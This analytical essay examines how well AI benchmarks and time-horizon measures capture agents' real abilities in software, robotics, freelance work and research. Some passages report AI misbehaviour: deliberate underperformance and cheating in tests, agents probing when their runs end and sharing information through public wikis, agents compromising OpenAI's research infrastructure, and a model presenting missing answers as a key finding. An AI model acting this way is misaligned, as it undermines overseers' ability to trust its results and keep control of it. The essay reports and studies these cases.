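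The mathematics result comes from only 12 problems. The software gains are tiny partly because the usual budgets were already large. McFadyen works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software tests by about 25%. Software tests therefore hide a good deal of ability if they stop at 1 million tokens, but little if they allow 16 million.

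METR gave Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 16 million. When METR raised Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code to 32 million, the model's time horizon barely changed.

McFadyen and colleagues found that letting agents submit more than one answer raised scores by 6 to 17 points, but they gave credit if any answer in a run was right, even if the agent couldn't tell which one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, further answers added 25 points when agents were told whether their answers were right and 9 points when they weren't. Someone who could give that feedback on a real question would usually know the answer already, though in software a good set of tests can provide it.

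Token budgets have made the largest difference in cybersecurity. AISI used to allow 2.5 million tokens for each task in its main set of hacking exercises. Raising this to 50 million increased the leading models' 80% horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The larger budget also made the past year's growth trend about 60% steeper, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. AISI had earlier said the longest task in the set was 12 hours long, so the 14-hour figure is probably partly extrapolated.

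A fixed token budget limits agents most on long tasks. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a person needs, both on METR's software tasks and on AISI's own hacking exercises. One simulated attack on a company network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI estimates that an hour-long task needs millions of tokens and a week-long task needs billions. Its fitted curve suggests that a week-long task of 40 hours needs at most 40 times as many tokens as an hour-long one, which would be closer to hundreds of millions. Either figure is far above the budgets METR used for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

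Extra budget also doesn't help an agent that stops early. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) told agents how long to keep working on each task. When asked to work for the longest time, Claude Fable 5.1 stopped early in 89% of runs, typically after about a third of the time. It may have finished many of those tasks, since it kept going much longer on open-ended work. GPT-6 Astra kept closer to the requested time, but in 14 of 158 runs it appeared to finish and then idled. Changing the scaffold affected this behavior much less than changing the model.

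### Projects longer than the measured horizon

In March 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about 12 hours, Cotra thought agents already had a horizon of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified software. Her examples included a web browser, a C compiler and a large game converted to another programming language.

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, which turns C code into instructions for a computer. They used nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 worth of computing. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor. Carlini, who works at Anthropic, says the agents worked without active human intervention, but InfoQ qualifies this with the word "Almost" in the title of its 2026 article, *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without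 Human Intervention... Almost*.

Few programs have a clearer specification than a C compiler. The language has a published standard, open-source compilers already exist, and building Linux is a demanding automatic test. The finished compiler averages only about 50 lines per session, so the agents evidently worked in small pieces. Chris Lattner, who created the C compiler Clang, reviewed the code for Modular and compared it to an early version by a strong undergraduate team. He called this remarkable, but considered the compiler a competent textbook design rather than original research. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Lattner concluded design and judgment become more important as AI automates coding.

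The conversion of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, was larger. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how Claude agents translated 535,496 lines from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days, for about $165,000. Up to 64 agents worked at once. One agent translated each piece of code, and at least two others looked for mistakes. Sumner, who created Bun and now works at Anthropic, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

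Three engineer-years are about 6,000 working hours, but this was not a 6,000-hour task in METR's sense. Bun had 1,448 source files, so the average is just over four hours per file, well within the measured horizon of the best models at the time. The agents still had to make all the files work together, which is harder to divide. They had two unusual advantages:

- The old program showed exactly what the new one had to do.
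- Bun already had tests that made more than a million individual checks, and these worked on the Rust version too.

Sumner also supervised closely. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried the process on three files first. When agents began to undo one another's changes, he had Claude forbid the commands that caused it. He monitored the work for most of the 11 days, and when something went wrong he changed the process rather than fixing the code by hand.

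Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, objects that the same tests had failed to catch many bugs in the old version, so passing them proves less than it seems. Kelley created Zig and is openly hostile to Sumner, but the point is fair. Sumner knows of 19 bugs that the conversion introduced, and his team has fixed them all. There is also some evidence from actual use. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the Rust version inside Claude Code, which suggests that it runs on millions of devices.

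In MirrorCode, the test from METR and Epoch AI, no human supervises the model. Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics program, a task Epoch thinks would take an engineer weeks. The original program again defines what counts as correct. In a reply to the "bigger boat" post, LawrenceC of METR said MirrorCode's tasks had turned out to be less representative of those in METR's main suite.

This evidence supports Cotra's claim about well-specified software, but it doesn't show that METR mismeasured a single agent's time horizon. Much of the extra output came from dividing the work among many agents, which a time horizon does not measure.

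### Unreleased models

METR's chart leaves out unreleased models, such as the early version of Claude Fable 5 that Sumner used to convert Bun in May. If a company uses a model internally for three months before release, and horizons double every 3.6 months, its best internal model has a horizon about 1.8 times as long as its best public one. With a six-month lead, the horizon is about 3.2 times as long.

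A constant delay does not change the growth rate, though a growing delay would make progress look slower than it is. Outsiders can rarely tell how long the delay is.

### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently than in real use. It could deliberately do badly to seem less dangerous, which would hide its ability. It could also try harder than usual or look for ways to exploit the grader, which would raise its score.

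METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a check for whether GPT-5 was failing tests on purpose. METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning and asked OpenAI a list of questions about whether the test results could be misleading. It concluded that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming deliberately. The same review found many cases of cheating. This kind of check works only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its decisions.

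A model can also score lower because it fails to recognize a test. The METR researcher thought GPT-5 showed poor awareness of its situation when it made offers to a nonexistent user, and that the lack of a real conversation might confuse it. Some agents seem to investigate their conditions more actively. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation of agents, probably from OpenAI's internal runs, that used an outside signal to find out when their runs would end and shared information through public wikis. This evidence doesn't show how many hours to add to a model's time horizon or subtract from it.

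### How much ability the tests hide

On software tasks like METR's, tests probably understated the ability of the leading models of late 2025 by less than a factor of two. Neither a specialized scaffold nor four times the budget clearly helped, and even the gap between good and bad scaffolds on Terminal-Bench is only about one doubling, which is smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Opus 4.5.

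Other tests have hidden more ability. AISI's old budget may have made the best models' horizons on hacking tasks look about seven times too short. On large software projects with a complete specification and good tests, Cotra's figures imply a factor of at least eight, though she was partly comparing teams of agents with single ones. There is much less sign of hidden ability where agents can't easily check their work. On HealthBench, a budget hundreds of times larger made almost no difference.

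These estimates may be too low for the strongest models of late 2026. Those models can attempt much longer tasks, which need more tokens, and AISI found that newer models benefit more from extra budget. A budget that was large enough for Opus 4.5 could therefore be too small for GPT-6 Astra. METR could check this by repeating its fourfold-budget experiment on the longer tasks it added in November.

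## Whether software gains carry over to other kinds of work

Nearly every task behind METR's chart involves software. Anyone who uses the chart to forecast other kinds of work assumes either that skill at software carries over to that work, or that AI companies can train models for other fields as successfully as they did for programming.

Software gains are likely to carry over to other kinds of work to some extent. Fixing a program and preparing a company's budget both require an agent to plan, keep track of what it has tried, and notice and recover from mistakes. An agent that writes good code can also use it to do other work, such as analysing sales figures, building a 3D model or moving a robot's arm.

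Software is unusually easy for a language model to learn. Reinforcement learning works well there because tests can check the results automatically, and there is a huge amount of public code to learn from. Programming also consists almost entirely of text, whereas an architect or a video editor has to judge how something looks.

### Time horizons in other fields

In July 2025 METR estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks, in fields that included science questions, contest mathematics, computer use and self-driving. It ran no new experiments. It took published scores, estimated how long people need for the tasks, and fitted almost the same curve as for its own suite:

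P(success) = c + (1 − c) × σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

The new term c is the chance of guessing correctly, which is one in four for a question with four possible answers. If a benchmark had results for separate tasks or difficulty levels, METR could estimate both the horizon h and the slope β. If it had only a total score, METR assumed the average slope of its own suite, about 0.6, and solved for the h that would produce that score. On METR's own suite, this shortcut usually gave a horizon within 25% of the full calculation.

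The best models of early 2025 had 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, contest mathematics and programming, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. On visual computer use, where an agent operates programs and websites much as a person would, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. These computer-use tasks were simple, according to Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI*. People solved about 73% of the tasks in OSWorld, one of the two computer-use tests, typically in less than two minutes. The best AI systems of the time solved a little over 40%.

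Inaccurate mouse clicks were a large part of the problem. The OSWorld paper reports them in more than 75% of the failures examined, often after the agent had written a correct plan. Faults in the test may also have exaggerated the gap, since Zhu and colleagues found that outdated websites had lowered scores on OSWorld's browser tasks by 28 points. But with METR's usual slope, raising a score from 40% to 68% lengthens the horizon only about fourfold, so most of the gap would remain.

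The estimates of how long tasks take humans were rougher than those in METR's own suite. Thomas Kwa timed himself on contest mathematics problems, getting 24 of 28 right, and based the times for programming contests on his practice for job interviews. For OSWorld, METR used the lengths of recorded demonstrations. Such estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but probably not by a factor of 50.

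METR did not give a time horizon for video understanding because video length had too little effect on accuracy. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes the amount of material a model has to take in from the number of dependent steps a task requires. A question about an hour-long video involves a lot of material but perhaps only a few steps. Marcus's example of a two-hour film therefore tests something quite different from a two-hour programming task, and models were already fairly good at the simpler, multiple-choice version of the film test.

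### Lower levels and slower growth

Sceptics often point to work that agents do badly today, and people who trust the trend reply that agents are improving quickly at that work too. Both can be right, because how well agents do a task now is separate from how fast they are improving at it.

If the horizon for computer use is 50 times shorter than for software, but both double every four months, computer use would reach today's software level in about 23 months, because a 50-fold increase takes about 5.6 doublings. METR interpreted its own results this way, with computer use improving at a similar rate to software but about two years behind.

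Slower growth matters much more because the gap keeps widening. METR also looked at Tesla's driver-assistance system, counting an hour of driving without a human taking over as success on an hour-long task. The system's horizon doubled only about every 20 months. At that rate, a horizon grows about 1.5-fold in a year, while one that doubles every four months grows eightfold, so the ratio between them increases more than fivefold. The Tesla figure may reflect one company more than driving in general, though. Drivers may use the system only where they trust it, and METR thought that Waymo, a rival, was probably far ahead.

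METR found no field in which growth was clearly slowing, but warned that people may build benchmarks mainly in fields where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, which METR calls the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly leave out.

Growth rates are also hard to compare if task length affects success more in one field than another. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers of how well AI did on more than 6,000 text-based job tasks. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. A rise from 60% to 70% over those 15 months is less than one doubling of the time horizon with METR's slope of 0.6 for the effect of task length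 on success, but more than four doublings with a slope of 0.1. The change in the success rate is therefore easier to interpret than the number of doublings.

Mertens and colleagues found that AI had improved gradually across many tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few of them. If the trend continues, they expect models to do most text-based tasks at a minimally sufficient quality 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. Their sample contains only tasks that a language model can attempt in text, so it can't show whether progress is equally broad on other kinds of tasks.

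### Where agents fail as tasks get longer

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened tasks to see where agents failed. They either added steps that the agent couldn't skip or combined several tasks into one. They defined a task's length as the fewest actions a perfect agent would need, so an agent's wasted actions don't add to it. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions.

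The study covers more than 3,100 attempts at tasks on websites, in operating systems, in databases and with simulated robots. In each field, success fell sharply once tasks passed a certain length. Agents handled longer tasks better in operating systems and databases, where they work through typed commands. On websites and with robots, success dropped sharply when tasks became only slightly longer. This fits METR's finding that agents' computer use lagged far behind their programming.

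Many failures came from bad plans for part of a task or from losing track of earlier instructions. One shopping agent filtered its search to show only new products and then, after visiting many more pages, put a refurbished one in the cart. An AI judge classified the causes of the failures and agreed closely with a human expert on a sample of 40.

Some decline follows from arithmetic, since an agent that succeeds at each of four unrelated tasks 80% of the time will complete all four only 41% of the time. Wang and colleagues also argue that stronger models alone are unlikely to fix the main failures, and that agents need better methods for planning and memory. Their evidence is thin, because the curves they plot come from two 2025 models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and they did not test several generations of models to see whether the point of collapse moves. METR's trend suggests that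 this point does move, at least in software.

### Freelance and office work

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) designed the Remote Labor Index to measure how much freelance work AI can do from start to finish. It contains 240 projects that professional freelancers had completed in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and product design. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human graders compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

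In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. Many of the failed submissions looked amateurish or were missing files. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) gives the figures Anthropic published in November: 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

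The best score therefore doubled about four times in 13 months, which makes it hard to argue that rapid progress is limited to software. The score can double only once more before it nears 100%, so the pace can't continue for long. Some of the increase may come from better test conditions. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project. By the time of Fable 5's test, the budget was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. Agents also had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticized the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out.

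The Center for AI Safety also tried to calculate time horizons from the results but couldn't, because success did not fall as projects got longer. If anything, it rose slightly. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. A statement such as "AI can do eight hours of freelance work" has no clear meaning if the type of work matters this much more than its length.

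Automatic feedback was a problem as well. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace the human graders and adjusted it until it matched their verdicts on older models. On newer models it was far too generous:

| Model | Accepted by human graders | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator, while its 3D model was crude. To notice this, an AI judge has to open the model in the right program and inspect it, and computer use is among agents' weakest skills. A company that trained its agents with a judge that can't do this would risk rewarding convincing fakes. Programming has this problem too, as the faulty tests in SWE-bench show, but checking code by running it is much easier than assessing a floor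 plan.

Epoch AI has tested AI models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, using the standards they apply to people. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November test of six models on Epoch's work. None met the standard for an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

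The best model at software isn't necessarily the best at other work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite being weak at software engineering. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports Anthropic's published figures, in which Fable 5.2 beat Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a test of code quality, 49.1% to 41.1%, but lost to it on business automation, 51.4% to 53.9%. Fable ran at a higher effort setting on the coding test, which may explain part of its lead there.

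Even very high scores would leave much office work untested. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests, GDPval and APEX-Agents. They expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness, but the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that involve dealing directly with a client or waiting a long time to see whether the work succeeded, both of which are part of running a business.

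### Robots

A language model usually controls a robot by writing code, so robots are a good test of whether programming skill is useful elsewhere. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't connect to a robot dog without help. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the experiment in June with Opus 4.7. Working alone, it was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at all the tasks the people had completed. The people were Anthropic employees with no robotics expertise, and part of the challenge was ordinary software work, such as connecting to the robot.

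Programs can also work without further help from the model that wrote them. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) describes a two-armed robot that ran programs developed with Opus 5.5. The robot succeeded in 92% of its trials on eight tasks, with no model guiding it during the trials.

Handling household objects is much harder. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports on models that controlled a simulated humanoid robot. Each model practised a task five times, kept its notes and code, and then made ten attempts in new rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and made no mistakes on the toy piano or the abacus. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model's robot finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

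The most direct evidence on transfer comes from *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) by Playground, a company that ranks robot-control systems. Playground compared 21 language models and found that models that were better at programming were usually better at controlling robots, with a rank correlation of 0.81. That could mean that coding skill transfers, or simply that stronger models are better at both.

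The newest models fit this pattern less closely. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the average coding percentile rose only from 79 to 86, but the robot rating rose by 317 points, which multiplies the odds of beating a given rival by about six. Between Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, the coding percentile rose from 64 to 84, but the robot rating rose by only 70 points, which multiplies the odds by 1.5. Playground suspects that some companies have begun to train their models specifically for robots, though public results can't confirm this.

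If Playground is right, AI companies can train models for another field directly, without waiting for software skills to carry over, as long as they can build good practice tasks for it. Simulators make such tasks possible for robots, because a program can check whether a dish is in the rack. The Center for AI Safety's experience with its judge suggests that good tasks will be harder to build for design work.

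According to Playground, the leading system's odds of beating an older reference system doubled about every five months for two years, then about every five weeks from September to November 2026. Three months is too short to support a long-term forecast, and performance is still low. On the hardest tasks in one test with real robots, the best language model fully completed one in ten, at about $115 per completed task.

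Good judgment in text doesn't always carry over to controlling a robot either. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written scenarios and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in text, but when controlling the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so such accidents would be rarer in ordinary use.

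### Mathematics

In 2026, AI systems solved many open problems in mathematics. These results are good evidence of ability beyond software. Memorization can't explain them the way it might explain a high score on SWE-bench, because nobody had published solutions to these problems.

But mathematics resembles programming in that it is mostly text, and a computer can check a proof written in a suitable formal language. METR's 2025 comparison had already put contest mathematics at about the same level as software, with a horizon that doubled roughly every three months. Mathematics was therefore never one of the lagging fields, so its progress can't show that those fields will catch up.

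Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting a known proof so that a computer could verify every step. Hinchcliffe reports that about 1,000 agents took part. Automatic checking is useful in such work because each agent can use a proof checker to find out whether its own piece is correct, much as the agents that translated Bun's code used its tests. Few managers or designers get feedback that fast or reliable.

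Anthropic also says that the models solved two open problems in black hole physics. This work is further from software, because a physicist has to judge whether the equations describe the right situation as well as whether the algebra is correct.

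## Whether success on tidy tasks predicts success on messy work

Like physics, most jobs and a lot of software work require judgments that a program can't check. METR calls work messy when it has features that tests tend to lack, such as unclear goals, other people, scarce feedback and mistakes with serious consequences.

As with fields outside software, forecasts depend most on whether agents just do worse at messy work or also improve at it more slowly.

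### METR's 16 messiness factors

Kwa and colleagues listed 16 factors that make a task messier and counted how many applied to each HCAST and RE-Bench task. Some concern feedback, such as instructions that don't explain the scoring or the lack of a ready way for the agent to check its own work. Others concern risk, such as limited resources or irreversible mistakes. The list also includes environments that change while the agent works, real-time coordination with others, the need to look for information, and new situations.

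Suppose a programmer has to repair a shop's payment system while customers are using it. Orders keep arriving, a wrong command could permanently delete some of them, and colleagues have to agree on what to switch off. Repairing a copy of the system, with a full set of tests, may involve just as much code but has hardly any of these factors. A task's length therefore doesn't determine how messy it is.

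Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks, even after allowing for task length. But success rates rose at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks, with no sign of levelling off on the messier ones. In 2025 this was METR's best evidence that agents lag on messy work but improve at it about as fast as they do on tidy work.

The evidence covers only a narrow range of messiness, though. The average task had about three of the 16 factors, and none had more than eight. Even the tasks in the "messier half" were fairly tidy, and a program graded all of them. The count also gives every factor equal weight, although a single irreversible mistake can matter more than all the other factors.

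METR describes its tasks as "cleaner" than real paid work. It later found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. In its merge study, maintainers would also have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. These results show that agents do worse by realistic standards, but not whether they are improving more slowly by those standards.

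### METR's November 2026 update

METR's November 20, 2026 update added longer and more open-ended work. The new tasks, TH2, take people up to 200 hours, compared with 30 hours for the longest task in TH1.1.

Kinniment and colleagues found that the time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. That is about tenfold growth in a year, with a range from about fivefold to more than fiftyfold. Even the slow end is faster than the seven-month doubling time in METR's first paper. The rapid growth of 2024 and 2025 also appears with much longer tasks, so it wasn't just a quirk of the old ones.

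TH2 may not stay useful for long either. The horizon needs 2.3 doublings to grow from one working week to 200 hours, which would take about eight months at the central rate and five to eleven months across the interval. Rough task times are also a problem, because if METR's estimates for the new tasks are no better than its earlier ones, a task listed at 200 hours could easily take 50.

Kinniment and colleagues also found that agents succeeded less often on costlier tasks. Longer tasks usually cost more, so this may largely reflect the familiar decline in success as tasks get longer. Their other main finding, that agents showed weaker judgment than experts where clear, fast feedback was missing, is more directly relevant to messiness.

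### Designing tests and judging arguments

In one of the judgment tasks, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, summarizing coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports results that seem to conflict. It says METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

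Both results can be true if a test design can be competent without being useful. A reviewer might find that a proposed test asks a clear question and has a workable grading method, but still not want to run it because it measures something METR can already measure. On that reading, Opus 5.5 had become roughly competent at the task without producing anything METR wanted to use. Citing only one of the results would either hide a year of improvement or overstate the value of the designs.

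Evaluation design is a demanding test of judgment because feedback comes late. A good evaluation measures something that matters, resists cheating and remains informative when a stronger model attempts it. The designer may not learn whether it does any of this until other people have spent weeks building and running it. This delay also makes the skill hard to train with reinforcement learning.

In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. No experiment can settle whether such an argument is good, so the comparison depends on human judgment. The models' lower performance could partly reflect a difference in taste, since philosophers also disagree with one another. But AI researchers need a similar skill to decide whether a proposal is worth a month of work.

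These tasks cannot yet show how fast judgment is improving, because two labels a year apart show the direction of change but not a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Every result takes up experts' time, and their standards may rise as they see better work.

Epoch AI has similarly warned that the acceleration it found in programming and mathematics may not extend to work that is harder to check. Progress did not speed up on a test in which models had no external tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on, but there was too little early data for this to be strong evidence.

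### What agents do for OpenAI's researchers

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI published data on the research work that its own staff hand over to coding agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that somebody actually wanted done, which makes it a better test of messy work than most benchmarks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

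| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. Serving code is programming, so the tasks don't divide simply into easy programming and difficult judgment. Agents may have struggled with serving code because it has to work quickly and correctly with a large existing system, whereas a test task usually comes with everything the agent needs.

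A shortage of computing power probably doesn't explain the failures, at least for the heaviest users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents, and quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

An agent can need human intervention on a task and still complete it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes an earlier OpenAI report, covering January to July, in which more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, agents and people together completed at least 70% of tasks of this length, twice the unassisted rate. Some interventions may also be a sign of good work, since a sensible agent asks a question when instructions are unclear.

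Success rates also don't measure how much damage failures do. An agent that merely fails a test task damages nothing outside the test, but on July 20, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

The two bands are enough for a rough time horizon, using METR's formula. The middle of the first band is about 2.8 hours on a logarithmic scale, and the middle of the second is one doubling longer. In October the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), were −0.16 and −0.62, so the slope β was 0.46 per doubling. The 50% horizon is then 2.8 × 2^(−0.16/0.46), or about 2.2 hours. The same calculation for both months gives:

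| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, but the 80% horizon hardly grew. The 80% result is much less reliable, because it extends a line through two points to tasks far shorter than either. If β was really 0.6 in both months, as on METR's original suite, both horizons doubled every three to four months, about as fast as on METR's own tasks. At 50% success, OpenAI's data show a trend fairly similar to METR's 2025 finding, but with much shorter horizons.

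### Naam's 33-fold gap

Naam argues from the same data that the best-known charts in AI are wrong. He compares the task length that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length that benchmarks would predict. To get the prediction, he converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a METR time horizon. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that the index combines many benchmarks into a single scale.

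| Predicted 80% horizon | Compared with OpenAI's | Compared with Google's |
|---|---|---|
| From the index, for the same models | 33 times | 41 times |
| From the AI 2027 scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| From the index, for the best model on September 1 | 133 times | 177 times |

AI 2027 is a forecast by the leaders of the AI Futures Project. The prediction in the last row is 26.7 hours, which implies an actual 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes calculated from the two bands.

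The 33-fold figure deserves more attention than the 133-fold one. If both use the same 12 minutes for OpenAI, the benchmark prediction behind the 33-fold figure is 6.6 hours at 80% success. With METR's usual slope, that is about 33 hours at 50%, close to the working week reported for models such as GPT-6 Astra in November. By the same conversion, the 26.7-hour prediction behind the 133-fold figure would mean more than 130 hours at 50%. That is over three working weeks, so the prediction probably overstates what METR's test would show for GPT-6 Astra. It may also describe another company's model.

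Naam has since answered three objections to his comparison. One is that the index may be the wrong measure, because its overall score includes mathematics, at which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is especially strong. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives the model 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. A horizon calculated from the overall score therefore probably overstates the model's skill at software. But the two-point difference is only half of the four points separating GPT-6 Astra from GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 162, so it is unlikely to explain much of a 33-fold gap.

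Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. This could affect the comparison that uses the best model available, but not the one that compares OpenAI's models with OpenAI's own data. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published comparable figures, so nobody outside the company can check whether its agents do much better at real work.

The third objection is that some delegated tasks may be impossible, which could matter a good deal. A researcher may ask for an experiment that cannot work or for data that do not exist. If a fifth of delegated tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent can only just reach 80%, so its measured 80% horizon is almost useless as a measure of its ability. Adjusting for this by dividing OpenAI's October success rates by 0.8 gives 57.5% and about 44%. The 80% horizon then rises from 16 minutes to about 44 minutes, and the 33-fold gap shrinks to about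 twelvefold.

Differences in how METR and OpenAI measure task length could shrink the gap further. METR times people who are new to a task. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, who know the code, a task will look shorter than on METR's scale. If that familiarity makes people five times as fast, a task that takes 12 minutes inside OpenAI would take METR's baseliners an hour, and the gap would fall from 33-fold to less than sevenfold. If a fifth of the tasks were also impossible, the gap would be about 2.5-fold. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show that the gap may have causes other than messiness.

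Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. The 80% horizon calculated above barely grew either, but that result depends on the slope. Changes in what people delegate also make the trend harder to interpret. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. Researchers may also learn which tasks agents do well and delegate more of those, which would exaggerate it.

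Agents succeeded on 79% of monitoring tasks but only 25% of tasks on serving code, so a change in the mix of tasks could shift the overall success rate considerably. If 60% of the tasks were monitoring and the rest were serving code, the overall rate would be about 57%. If monitoring fell to 30% of the tasks, the rate would drop to about 41% with the same agents. OpenAI could test for this effect by giving each new model the same set of old tasks.

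A large gap remains at 50% success, even without relying on Naam's index or the uncertain 80% figures, because a working week is about 18 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours. Closing it would take a little over four doublings, or 15 months at METR's current rate, if agents improve as quickly at real work. There is much less evidence for slow improvement at real work than for this gap, since unassisted success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

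### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI's tests on its own work avoid some of these problems because every model gets the same tasks and people grade the results. No model passed the November round reported by Hong, but Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The two score about the same on Epoch's index, so a combined benchmark score did not reflect a large difference between them on this work. However, a test at one organization may favor one model's style.

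Each percentage is the share of the requirements for a human employee that the work meets. At 100%, Epoch could hand the task over to AI. Hong and colleagues stress that a task scored at 65% is still a failure, because Epoch would reject or revise the same work from a person. The easier requirements may also account for much of the score. In October, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments.

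In one of the October failures, weak judgment spoiled competent technical work. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. The experiment ran and produced numbers, so a simple automatic check might well have passed it. A researcher would have been expected to ask why so many answers were missing.

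Agents did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required them to infer a standard from examples. Given many examples of Epoch's graphics, Fable 5.1 produced a chart cluttered with information, while Epoch's designer drew a simple one. In November, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This is a serious weakness in an agent working alone, because checking its own work helps little if it can't recognize a better version.

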